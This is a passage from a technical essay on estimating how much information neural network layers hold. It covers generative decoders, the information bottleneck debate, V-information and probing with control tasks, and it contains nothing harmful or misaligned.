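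This is a demanding comparison, because the nearest training picture is the best of tens of thousands and the random sample is a single attempt. Still, the decoder is given h, and a perfect decoder's sample would always be the closer of the two. The result for layer 3 on CIFAR-10 therefore means some of the variety in those samples comes from the decoder's mistakes. The samples visibly change most at this layer, so they probably exaggerate how much of the picture the layer has lost. We can't correct the bound for this, because no formula converts a distance between activations into nats.

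### What the round-trip check misses

A decoder can pass the round-trip check perfectly and still be badly wrong. In the eight-number example, the pair layer records only which pair x belongs to. A decoder for this layer might give the first member of the correct pair a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. Every sample would belong to the correct pair, so every round trip would reproduce h, but anyone looking at the samples would wrongly conclude that the layer records the exact number.

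This decoder scores badly on log-probability. Half the time the true number is the one it gave probability 0.01, for a loss of 6.6 bits, and the bound comes out at about −0.3 bits. The cautious decoder from the same example puts 0.4 on each member of the pair. A fifth of its samples fail the round trip, but its bound is 1.68 bits out of a possible 2. Maximising log-probability therefore favours decoders that err towards too much variety, which is the kind of error the round-trip check is good at finding.

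Generative adversarial networks tend to make the opposite error. Nash and colleagues compared their samples from layer 3 with samples from the stacked GAN, which Xun Huang and colleagues had conditioned on the same layer of an equivalent classifier. The GAN's samples varied much less than Nash and colleagues' samples, and also less than the nearest training pictures. Huang and colleagues had needed an extra term in the training objective, with a weight set by hand, to stop the GAN from producing a single picture for each representation.

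The training pictures are useful here because they are real, so their variety doesn't come from a decoder. Nash and colleagues drew 1,024 decoder samples for each of several pictures and set the closest six beside the six nearest training pictures. However, these training pictures don't share the original's exact activations, so they may well differ from it in ways that h rules out.

The variety of the samples can't be checked directly against data because, as Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) point out in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, a rich representation usually comes with only one picture. A decoder conditioned on the label "dog" is trained on thousands of pictures of dogs, but one conditioned on 2,048 activations gets only one picture for each set of activations and has to generalize from similar cases to the other pictures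 that could have produced that set.

### Diffusion decoders for larger pictures

Bordes and colleagues applied the same idea to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. These networks learn to give similar outputs for altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops or colourings. They have a large backbone with a small "projector" on top. The training objective applies to the projector's output, but practitioners usually discard the projector after training because the backbone's activations work better for classification.

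The decoder, RCDM, is a diffusion model that produces 256-by-256-pixel images, whereas PixelCNN++ studies mostly stop at 32 by 32. A learned layer reduces the 2,048 backbone activations to 512 numbers, which adjust the decoder's internal signals in every residual block. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each representation, without labels.

Samples from the backbone stay close to the original photograph, while those from the projector share only its general content and vary in their surroundings. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the projector is mostly responsible for ignoring the alterations used in training. This fits the classification results, in which a simple classifier reaches 69.1 to 74.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet from the backbones of four networks and 61.2 to 64.9 percent from their projectors. They also found that self-supervised backbones keep more detail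 about backgrounds and the style of objects than a network trained on labels does, though both keep the object's size and the background's colours.

Their version of the round-trip check uses ranks instead of distances. They feed a sample back through the network, rank 50,000 validation pictures by how similar their representations are to the sample's, and record the rank of the picture that supplied h. Its average rank was 1.00 for a network called Dino and 1.01 for another called Swav, where 1 is the best possible.

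This is strong evidence that the samples contain information from h, but it demonstrates only a limited amount. Picking one picture out of 50,000 takes at most 10.8 nats, and a 256 by 256 photograph has nearly 200,000 colour values. A decoder could invent all the fine detail, such as blades of grass, and still pass the test. Bordes and colleagues present RCDM as a visualisation tool and don't calculate a bound with it, so there is no log-probability to measure how much of the detail is right.

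The RCDM paper contrasts its method with IC-GAN, which also generates pictures from a representation but learns from up to 50 neighbouring training pictures for each representation. IC-GAN is designed to produce samples that spread over the whole neighbourhood, so their variety depends on that design choice as well as on the representation, as with the stacked GAN.

### Convincing pictures from shuffled data

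A strong image generator can produce a realistic picture from almost no information. Neuroscientists have run into this problem when using brain scans to reconstruct what a person sees. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two well-known methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both first translate brain activity into features that an AI model uses to describe pictures, including features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. A diffusion model then turns these features into an image.

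Both methods worked fairly well on the Natural Scene Dataset (NSD), for which volunteers looked at photographs in a scanner. Shirakawa and colleagues then tried them on Deeprecon, a data set whose test pictures come from categories that don't occur in training. The output still looked realistic but no longer resembled what the person had seen, even when that was a simple geometric shape. An older method, iCNN, which uses the activations of the image classifier VGG19, gave faithful reconstructions on both data sets.

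They also tested StableDiffusionReconstruction on meaningless input. In the scans for the NSD test pictures, they shuffled the values of each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) independently across pictures, which should destroy all information about what the person saw. When they then followed the original study's procedure of generating five images and keeping the one most similar to the true picture, the selected images were still convincing.

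The selection step explains part of this, because it uses the true picture that the method is supposed to recover. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select images this way, and a follow-up report on this line of work showed three out of five images chosen at random. Nash and colleagues report the closest of ten samples in their round-trip check, but they also give the figure for a single random sample, so readers can see how much the selection helps.

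The data set explains much of the rest. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the text features of the NSD pictures, they found only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test pictures fell into the same clusters. With so few kinds of picture, one of five attempts can easily be close to the original.

The translation step makes this worse. A linear model trained on N pictures predicts

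ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where yᵢ is the feature vector of training picture i and the weights mᵢ depend on the new brain scan. Every prediction is a mixture of training features. If those features vary in only a few directions, the predictions do too, whatever the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In simulations, adding more clusters to the training data solved the problem even when the total number of examples stayed the same, and the number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions.

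Common accuracy measures can hide the collapse. In pairwise identification, a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Suppose that a method always recognises the right category and knows nothing else. With k equally common categories, its expected score is

(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × 1

This is 75 percent for two categories and 98.75 percent for forty. Shirakawa and colleagues also used a harder test, which checked whether the predicted CLIP features were closer to the true picture than to any of 8,859 training pictures. The success rate was almost zero. The VGG19 features in iCNN did moderately well on the same test.

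### Generators and their priors

Shirakawa and colleagues also test the generator alone, in what they call a recovery check. They skip the brain data and give the generator the true features of the picture. If the generator can't recover the picture from these, better brain scans won't help. This check compares pictures, unlike the round-trip check, which compares activations. Both text-guided methods returned images that had the right kind of content but did not look like the original. iCNN returned an image that closely resembled the original.

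They then tried to recover the input from single layers of VGG19 with three kinds of generator. Adjusting the pixels directly, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, gave reasonable pictures up to about the 11th of 19 layers. Adding a weak prior, a network whose structure favours picture-like output but which was not trained on any photographs, extended this to the 13th layer. A generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th.

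The activations were the same each time, so the depth at which the picture seems to disappear depends on the generator. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the higher layers preserve much of the pixel-level information. Their conclusion is right for details peculiar to the original, such as an odd colour or an unusual pose, because the generator could only have got them from the activations. It is less certain for details that most pictures of that kind share, which the trained generator could have added by itself.

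The brain results don't transfer directly to hidden layers. Brain scans are noisy and scarce, while researchers can record a network's activations exactly and for as many pictures as they like. A decoder therefore has a much better chance of learning what h contains. The case study also covered only two text-guided methods and one person from each data set. Shirakawa and colleagues say that NSD remains valuable and that pictures of decoded meaning can be useful, as long as nobody mistakes them for reconstructions.

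Later work has taken up the criticism. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes the same failure, in which the output turns into the generator's typical picture for the inferred class as the brain data has less influence on it. The review recommends the recovery check, though in studies of imagined pictures, researchers can run it only on pictures that the same volunteers saw. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) includes Deeprecon among its data sets, along with NSD and recordings of mental imagery.

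Detail that the decoder invents can't push the bound above the true mutual information. If the decoder puts most of its probability on the wrong fur for a dog, it gives the original photograph a low probability and the bound falls. If it spreads its probability over many kinds of fur, the fur adds nothing to the bound. A single sample can still mislead, because PixelCNN++ may draw sharp, convincing fur for a layer that has kept only the dog's colour and outline. Several samples from the same h would help, unless the decoder draws the same fur every time.

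## Tracking information over training

An image classifier only has to output a class, so most of the detail in a picture is of no use to it. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed around 2000, defines an ideal representation for such a task. The representation should hold as much information as possible about the label y and as little as possible about the input x, which means minimising

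I(x;h) − β I(y;h)

where β sets how much a nat about the label is worth. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training moves a network towards this ideal, even though the formula is not part of the training objective.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a network with five small hidden layers, of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary digits into two classes. Throughout training, they plotted each layer's information about the input, I(x;h), against its information about the label, I(y;h), on a chart called the information plane. Both values rose during a short fitting phase. In the much longer compression phase that followed, I(x;h) fell while the layers kept their information about the label.

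Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. They also argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise to examples outside the training set.

### Bins and saturated units

The units in this network used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate I(x;h), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated all activations in a bin as identical.

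Consider a single tanh unit that receives 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 from four equally likely inputs. As its weights grow during training, all four numbers grow in proportion:

| Size of weights | Activations | Bins occupied | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | 0.987 and three values above 0.9999 | 1 | 0 bits |

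The estimate rises and then falls, although in exact arithmetic the unit holds 2 bits throughout because its four activations differ at every stage. A ReLU unit with the largest weights would output 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, which are far enough apart that the estimate would stay at 2 bits with bins of the same width.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found this pattern in whole networks. The estimate fell late in training when tanh units saturated, but not in networks with linear units or ReLUs. It also fell when they computed every update from the full training set, which removes the randomness of small batches. They found no evident causal link between this compression and generalisation, since each occurred in some networks without the other.

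When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part, even in cases where their total information about the input kept rising. This loss happened during fitting, not in a separate phase afterwards. Measuring only the total information can therefore miss the loss that the theory is about.

### Two tests with decoders

A generative decoder doesn't need bins. Nash and colleagues used PixelCNN++ decoders to test the claim on their MNIST classifier, which has ReLU units and so should not compress if Saxe and colleagues are right. They trained new decoders on the classifier after 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weight updates. The classifier needs about 50,000 updates to converge. In every layer, the bound rose and then fell significantly.

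Nash and colleagues present this as a reproduction, in ReLU networks, of the 2017 result. They suggest that Saxe and colleagues may have missed the fall because of their estimators, which work poorly on large layers.

They also trained a second classifier on only 100 digits and without dropout, so that it would overfit. Its layers had considerably higher bounds than those of the normal classifier, which they take as support for a link between compression and generalisation. But the two classifiers differ in both the amount of data and the use of dropout, and either could have changed how easily PixelCNN++ decodes the activations. Once a network has fitted its 100 digits, its weights also probably change little, so its layers may have stayed closer to their early state. Training two more classifiers, one with each change alone, would separate the effects of data and dropout, but it would not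 show whether compression affects generalisation.

Darlow and Storkey ran the larger test, training their ResNet on the CINIC-10 photographs. They tracked the information about the input in layers h2, h3 and h4, where h4 is h3 after an averaging step that leaves a sixteenth as many numbers. Their lower bound on this information rose for the first 5 to 10 of the 200 epochs, then fell by 267 nats in h2, 120 in h3 and 67 in h4. It began falling first in h4. The measured information about the class kept rising in every layer.

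The earliest of these layers lost the most information, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. The inequality only requires h2 to hold at least as much information about the input as h3 at any given moment. It doesn't limit how much either layer loses during training.

The bound for h3 was lower at the end of training than at random initialisation. Yet samples from the untrained network look like poor renditions of their classes, while those from the trained network are recognisable horses and trucks. The bound counts all the detail in a picture, whether or not it helps anyone recognise the object. The largest fall in the bound was for h2, where the samples changed only in overall hue and colour, not in shape.

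### The size of the falls

The three falls are 0.125, 0.056 and 0.031 bits per dimension. Salimans and colleagues list earlier image models' scores on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are the same size. PixelCNN++ scored 2.92. The previous best model, PixelRNN, scored 3.00, and Gated PixelCNN, which PixelCNN++ directly modifies, scored 3.03.

| Change | Bits per dimension | Nats per picture |
|---|---|---|
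| Fall in h2 during training | 0.125 | 267 |
| Gain from Gated PixelCNN to PixelCNN++ | 0.11 | 234 |
| Gain from PixelRNN to PixelCNN++ | 0.08 | 170 |
| Fall in h3 during training | 0.056 | 120 |
| Fall in h4 during training | 0.031 | 67 |

The falls in h3 and h4 are smaller than the gain from one generation of image models to the next, and the fall in h2 is only slightly larger. The comparison is rough, because the model scores come from another data set and from models that were not given h. Still, a strong image model from 2016 missed at least 170 nats per picture that a better model recovered a year later, and later diffusion models have recovered several hundred more. So the gap between the bound and the true mutual information could easily be larger than any of the three falls.

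If the gap between the bound and the true mutual information stays constant, even a large gap doesn't affect the measured falls, so they are in doubt only if a layer's gap changed between the tenth epoch and the last.

The gap between the bound and the true mutual information may stay roughly constant over training, because Darlow and Storkey used the same decoder design, the same images and the same 250 epochs of decoder training at every stage. A general weakness of PixelCNN++ with photographs, such as its trouble with overall structure, should therefore affect all stages about equally. But the gap could still vary, because the classifier's hidden representation changes from stage to stage and the decoders had not converged.

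Some of the fall may therefore occur only because PixelCNN++ learns the late code more slowly than the early one. Darlow and Storkey could check this from their existing runs by calculating each fall after 150, 200 and 250 epochs of decoder training. If the falls keep shrinking, incomplete decoder training explains at least part of them.

The initial rise is also hard to explain unless the gap changed. The ResNet uses leaky ReLUs, which have no flat part, so by the argument from distinct representations, even a random network should give practically every picture its own activations in h3. Apart from rounding, h3 would then hold all the information about the input from the start, so the true value could not rise. The bound did rise, so the gap must have shrunk. If the gap can shrink during the first ten epochs, it can presumably grow again over the next 190.

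### What the changing samples add

The samples are the best evidence that the layers themselves changed. After ten epochs, samples from h3 still had the background colours of the original photograph. After 200 epochs, the samples still showed cars and trucks, but the vehicles, grass, sky and water came out in different colours. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the classifier doesn't need these colours. If the decoder had merely become worse overall, there would be no reason for the samples to vary mainly in features that don't matter for the class.

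Some irrelevant details did survive, such as the trees behind one truck. The samples also come from the same unconverged decoders as the bound, so they aren't an independent check on it. They can't show whether the layer has erased the colour of the car or still records it in differences between activations that have become too small for PixelCNN++ to pick up.

Darlow and Storkey also trained the network as an autoencoder, and the bound again fell late in training. An autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, so every part of the picture is relevant to its task. They call the result surprising and suggest that the network may find a code that is easier for its decoder to use, even if that code loses some information.

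The autoencoder's own decoder, treated as a rounded Gaussian, gives a second lower bound on the information in the same layer. It is trained to minimize squared error, and a smaller error gives a higher bound. The error presumably falls as training continues, so this bound probably rose while the PixelCNN++ bound fell. Both bounds can be correct, because the true value only has to lie above both of them, but the direction of either bound alone doesn't show whether the true value rose or fell.

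The autoencoder may also have actually lost information, since squared error barely penalizes it for discarding faint random variation in each pixel, which can amount to hundreds of nats. But this explanation is also a problem for the information bottleneck theory. If a network compresses its input even when the task is to keep all of it, compression is not specifically the removal of information the task doesn't need.

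### Why the estimates disagree

Geiger reviewed twenty studies that estimated information during training. Six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. He argues that studies using different estimators can't really contradict each other, because their charts plot different quantities under the same axis labels.

Most of these estimators depend on the geometry of the activations. Suppose a classifier maps 10,000 test digits to ten tight clusters, one per class. If each cluster fits inside its own bin, the binned estimate is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But if all the activations still differ slightly, they distinguish every test digit, which takes 13.3 bits. Shrinking all the activations towards zero can lower the estimate in the same way. Methods that add noise to the activations are similarly sensitive to its strength, which has the same effect as bin width.

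With very narrow bins or very wide layers, nearly every picture lands in its own combination of bins, so the estimate stays at log N for N pictures throughout training. Geiger reports this for the convolutional layers of several networks. These layers seem to map the data set one-to-one the whole time, and the networks still classify well.

Compression also depends on the training method. In one study that Geiger covers, ReLU networks compressed on average only with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. In another, there was no compression without it. Darlow and Storkey also used weight decay, which may have contributed to the falls in information they measured. However, their network rescales its activations after each convolution, which should offset any simple shrinking.

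Estimators based on neural networks also give conflicting results. Darlow and Storkey found that information fell most in earlier layers. A study that used MINE on another image classifier found compression in the deep layers from the first epoch and little or none in the early ones. Shwartz-Ziv himself, in later work with Alexander Alemi, studied infinite ensembles of very wide networks, for which the mutual information is finite, and found no compression.

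Geiger concludes that a network can generalise well even if the estimate of mutual information doesn't fall. He still thinks the charts usefully summarise how activations cluster and separate. He agrees that Darlow and Storkey's samples fit their curves, but questions how much the samples or the curves can show about the layers.

Clustering may also cause the PixelCNN++ bound to fall. If the representations of pictures in the same class move closer together while the classes move apart, the differences within a class become a small part of the signal the decoder receives. The decoder could learn to amplify these differences, but that may take more training than it gets.

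### A network that cannot forget

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues tested in 2018 whether a network has to lose information in order to generalise. They built i-RevNet, a convolutional classifier with invertible layers. The input can be recovered exactly from any of these layers, so I(x;h) equals H(x) throughout training. The network still generalises well, so losing information about the input in these layers can't be necessary for generalisation.

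Darlow and Storkey accept that i-RevNet keeps the irrelevant information, but suggest that it gradually separates this from the relevant information so that the final classification step can discard it. This is plausible, and it would mean that a classifier must still ignore most of its input at some point, but that its hidden layers don't have to discard it.

An i-RevNet would also be a good test for decoders. Its true information can't change, so any rise or fall in a PixelCNN++ bound for its layers would come from a change in the gap. A fall of 100 or 200 nats would mean that the ResNet results could be explained without any loss of information, while a flat curve would make those results more convincing. Neither Nash and colleagues nor Darlow and Storkey tried this.

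### Networks with noise

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the output of every unit so that the mutual information would be finite and could change over training. The network runs with this noise, so each layer passes it on to the next. If the activations for two pictures move closer together than the typical size of the noise, later layers can't reliably tell the pictures apart, so this clustering reduces the mutual information.

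In such networks I(x;h) is well defined, but its value depends on how much noise the researchers choose to add. Geiger reports that I(x;h) rose and fell several times during training in a noisy version of the small 2017 network. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they did not shrink the activations along some directions, prevented compression, and some networks classified very well without any clustering. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the size of the layer, so the method works only for small networks.

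Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to extend it to a five-layer convolutional MNIST classifier. They added noise after each layer, used an autoencoder to reduce each image to four numbers, and also reduced each layer's activations to four numbers. They then estimated the mutual information between the two sets of numbers using a method based on distances between neighbouring points.

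Their curves show no clear large-scale compression phase. There may be several shorter phases of fitting and compression, and their number seems to vary by layer. The first compression phase began just as the classifier's error started to fall faster, whereas in the original theory, compression comes after most of the fitting is done.

The mutual information between the two short lists is well defined and can't exceed the noisy layer's information about the full picture, but it may be far lower. Butakov and colleagues prove that, however much information there is, the best linear summary (by squared error) can lose all of it. Handwritten digits seem to vary in about 12 or 13 independent ways, so four numbers must leave out a good deal. A layer could lose fine detail about the digits without changing these curves, while the PixelCNN++ bound would probably fall most when such detail is lost.

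### Binary networks

In a binary network, each unit outputs only 0 or 1. A layer of ten units has at most 1,024 possible patterns, and if the network is deterministic, its information about the input is simply the entropy of those patterns:

I(x;h) = H(h)

Researchers can estimate this by counting how often each pattern occurs, without a decoder or arbitrary bins. A fall in the estimate means that more pictures share a pattern or that some patterns have become much more common than others.

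Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, first worked out when such counts are reliable. The limit is about ten units per layer with the 10,000 MNIST test images, and about seven with the roughly 800 test inputs they held out from the 2017 data set. In wider layers, nearly every input produces its own activation pattern, so the estimate stays near log₂ N, where N is the number of inputs, regardless of the true value. For a layer of eight units stored at 8 bits each, a reliable count would take about 10³⁵ samples, so several earlier studies of binary and low-precision networks were well outside the reliable range.

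An experiment with 375 networks on four data sets compared the most information each layer held about its input during training with its average over the last 50 epochs. Most layers ended at least 25 percent below their peak. In one MNIST network, a layer of ten units finished only slightly above log₂ 10 bits, so it had nearly collapsed to one pattern per digit. This is real compression, and the network was 96.8 percent accurate.

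In the examples of binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that the rise in ordinary networks may come from binning. Small random weights in an ordinary network produce small activations, which occupy few bins, but in a binary network such weights produce random patterns of 0s and 1s with high entropy.

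The evidence for a link between information and generalisation was much weaker. Each type of network was trained with different strengths of weight decay, and the information in a layer at the end of training was correlated with test accuracy. The theory predicts a negative correlation, with higher accuracy when the layer keeps less information.

| Data set | Network type | Rank correlation between information and accuracy |
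|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | 20-unit layers | −0.36 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

Across 19 combinations of layer and network type, 12 correlations were significantly positive, four were significantly negative, and three were not significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates. One reason for the mixed results is that a layer can have little information either because it has dropped what is irrelevant or because it has failed to learn what is relevant. Strong weight decay can cause the second kind of compression, which makes the network worse.

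This experiment has the clearest measurement of them all, but it only covers layers that can hold about 10 bits, while the ResNet layers may hold thousands. A layer of ten binary units has to merge most photographs because it has too few patterns for them, so its compression can't show that a wide layer of real-valued units would also compress. The experiment also counts a layer as compressing whenever its information ends below its peak, even if that information is rising again at the end of training.

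### Language-model training

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extend the claim of two phases to language models. They examined saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open models, using 10,000 text samples from the web. In the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, the estimated information about both the input and the text to be predicted first rose. The information about the input then fell slowly for most of training, starting around when the prediction error levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but did not compress in the same way afterwards.

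Their estimator is a soft version of binning. It rescales every activation vector to length 1 and compares it with a set of random directions. The vector is then divided among these directions according to how closely it points towards each, and averaging over many vectors gives a distribution with an entropy H(Z). The information about a label X is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(X = x) H(Z|X = x)

with each entropy divided by its largest possible value. The label is usually the current token, though Conklin and colleagues also use the last two, three or four tokens.

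Information about the current token is very different from information about the whole input. Suppose that a model learns to represent the word "bank" differently in texts about rivers and about money. The activations for "bank" now point in more varied directions, so H(Z|X = bank) rises, and the estimated information about the current token can fall. But the activations now contain more information about the context, and they may still identify the word. Consistent with this, the larger OLMo2 models have proportionally less information about single tokens and more about combinations of tokens than the smallest one.

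The information about longer combinations of tokens also fell late in training, so added context of this simple kind can't be the whole explanation. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely keep different last-token activations during training, so the true information about the prompt doesn't fall. Conklin and colleagues say they don't estimate the true entropy of the activations, only a figure for a particular sample of text that allows comparisons between models. This figure is a well-defined summary of how activation directions relate to tokens, and a fall in it is a change in the geometry of the activations.

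Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. The ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text correlated with benchmark performance (r = 0.52), but information about the following text alone did not. Models within a family share much of their data and training recipe, so these aren't 47 independent cases, and a correlation across finished models doesn't show that compression made any of them better. Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training, but they haven't yet tested this.

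## Separating what the layer holds from what the decoder can read

When a PixelCNN++ bound falls, either the layer has lost information about the picture or the decoder can read less of what the layer holds. Researchers disagree about how to tell which has happened, and especially about how strong the decoder should be.

On one view, the decoder is a measuring instrument and should be as strong as possible, because a better decoder only tightens the lower bound. The opposing view is that a very strong decoder may extract detail that the later layers of the classifier could never use, so its score is a poor measure of the information available to them. A weak decoder doesn't solve this, because a low score may reflect only the decoder's own limits.

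One side wants the mutual information I(x;h), which doesn't depend on which decoder reads h. The other wants the amount of information about x that a particular kind of decoder can extract from h, which needs a separate definition.

### Information for a stated reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give that definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else.

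They solve this by specifying the reader first. A predictive family V is the set of models that the reader may use. Each model must return a probability distribution over x, both when given h and when h is missing, which they write as ∅. V must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that if any model in V gives the forecast P for some h, V also contains a model that gives P for every h and for ∅. The reader can therefore always ignore h. Many neural networks can do this by setting their weights on h to zero.

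The uncertainty about x is then the lowest average loss that any model f in the family can reach, without h or with it:

H_V(x) = min E[−log f[∅](x)]

H_V(x|h) = min E[−log f[h](x)]

The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(h→x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x|h)

(If the family has no single best model, the minimum stands for the value that its models approach.)

The scrambled layer from the eight-number example holds 3 bits about x. Its V-information is 0 bits for a decoder family that can't read the layer's code and 3 bits for one that contains the right lookup table.

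If V contains every possible model, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed width, V-information equals the total variance of x multiplied by R², the share of that variance the regression explains. V-information is never negative, and is zero when x and h are independent.

The arrow in I_V(h→x) is needed because this quantity depends on direction, while ordinary mutual information is the same both ways. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. A hidden layer may be a mild case of this, since computing h from a picture takes one pass through the network, but recovering the picture from h can be difficult.

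### How computation creates usable information

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on h can increase its mutual information with x, but a calculation can increase its V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a public key using RSA, a standard cipher. With unlimited computation, one could work out either version from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the text's topic. But a family of ordinary language-processing models can predict the topic only from the plain text. For that family, decryption raises the V-information from about zero to a useful amount. A family that already included the decryption algorithm would gain nothing from having the text decrypted first.

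An image classifier does something similar. The raw pixels contain all the information about the class that any later layer could have, but a linear model can't predict the class well from them. After several layers of computation, it can. The V-information that linear models can extract about the class has increased, even though the mutual information can't have increased.

Some codes may be unreadable to any practical decoder. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long sequence. A million-bit sequence generated from a 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of entropy. But cryptographers believe that, for a good generator, no algorithm without the seed can distinguish the sequence from a million coin flips in a realistic running time. If a layer encrypted its activations this way, no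 decoder of practical size could recover anything from them. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a cipher, but the example shows that even if a decoder's score levels off as its size increases, the rest of the information may still be there.

### What the sampling guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues also prove that V-information can be estimated from samples. Suppose that every log-probability from every model in V lies between −B and B. Take N pairs of x and h, and find the models in V that fit these pairs best, with and without h. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the resulting estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

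4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its models can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does.

This doesn't contradict the limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats that McAllester and Stratos proved, because V-information is not a lower bound on mutual information. PixelCNN++ cannot store the list of 550 billion photographs used in their proof, so its loss on them would still be several thousand nats. For this family, the list and the true distribution have nearly the same V-entropy, although their entropies are very different.

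However, the guarantee is too loose to be much use for PixelCNN++. With losses capped at 17,040 nats, 90,000 pictures and 99 percent confidence, the second term alone is about 370 nats, which is more than any of the falls that Darlow and Storkey measured during training. The first term could be much larger for a network of this size.

Scoring the trained decoders on held-out pictures gives far more precise averages, but it doesn't show how close these decoders are to the best in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training isn't guaranteed to find the optimum in a large model family, so researchers have to assume that the converged model is good enough.

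### When PixelCNN++ measures V-information

Let V be the set of all weight settings of a PixelCNN++ with a fixed architecture. An unconditional decoder estimates H_V(x), and a decoder with access to h estimates H_V(x|h). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference-of-entropies estimate, which can exceed the mutual information. This flaw doesn't apply when the same calculation is used to estimate V-information, because V-information is defined as this difference.

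The two decoders must have the same design, and researchers must test them on new pictures from the same population. Both should also have finished training. The estimate is too low if only the decoder given h stops early, and too high if only the unconditional one does. Darlow and Storkey come close to meeting these conditions, but their decoders hadn't finished training.

A restricted family can use less than the Shannon mutual information, as *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) states, and often does, but its V-information can also be higher. Suppose a family can only make forecasts that give one of the eight numbers a probability of 0.65 and each of the others 0.05. Its average loss is 3.86 bits without h, and 0.62 bits if h reveals the number. The V-information is therefore 3.24 bits, more than the 3-bit entropy of x, because the family forecasts so badly without h.

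A positive V-information shows that h carries some information about x, because it would be zero if the two were independent. But its size depends on both the layer and the decoder family, since we can measure it only by choosing a family of decoders.

How h enters the decoder is also part of what defines the family. Nash and colleagues used PixelCNN++ decoders for both their second and third layers, but the two belong to different families because one takes h as maps and the other takes it as a list.

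If the family really is the same, ranking two layers no longer requires equal gaps. According to Frey and Ethayarajh, V-information allows comparisons between different transformations of the same input for a fixed family, and two layers of a network are two such transformations. If layer 1 scores higher, it has more usable information for that family, whatever the true mutual information is.

### Control tasks and the strongest probe

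Language researchers had the same argument about probes. A probe is a model, usually a small one, that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's activations. High accuracy could mean that the activations represent the property, or that the probe has learned the task by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for the second possibility. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and they recommend probes with high selectivity.

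They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take account of context:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on real labels, but it is much better at memorising. ELMo's layer 1 gives higher accuracy, but layer 2 gives higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can more easily identify the word itself from layer 1 and use that to predict its part of speech.

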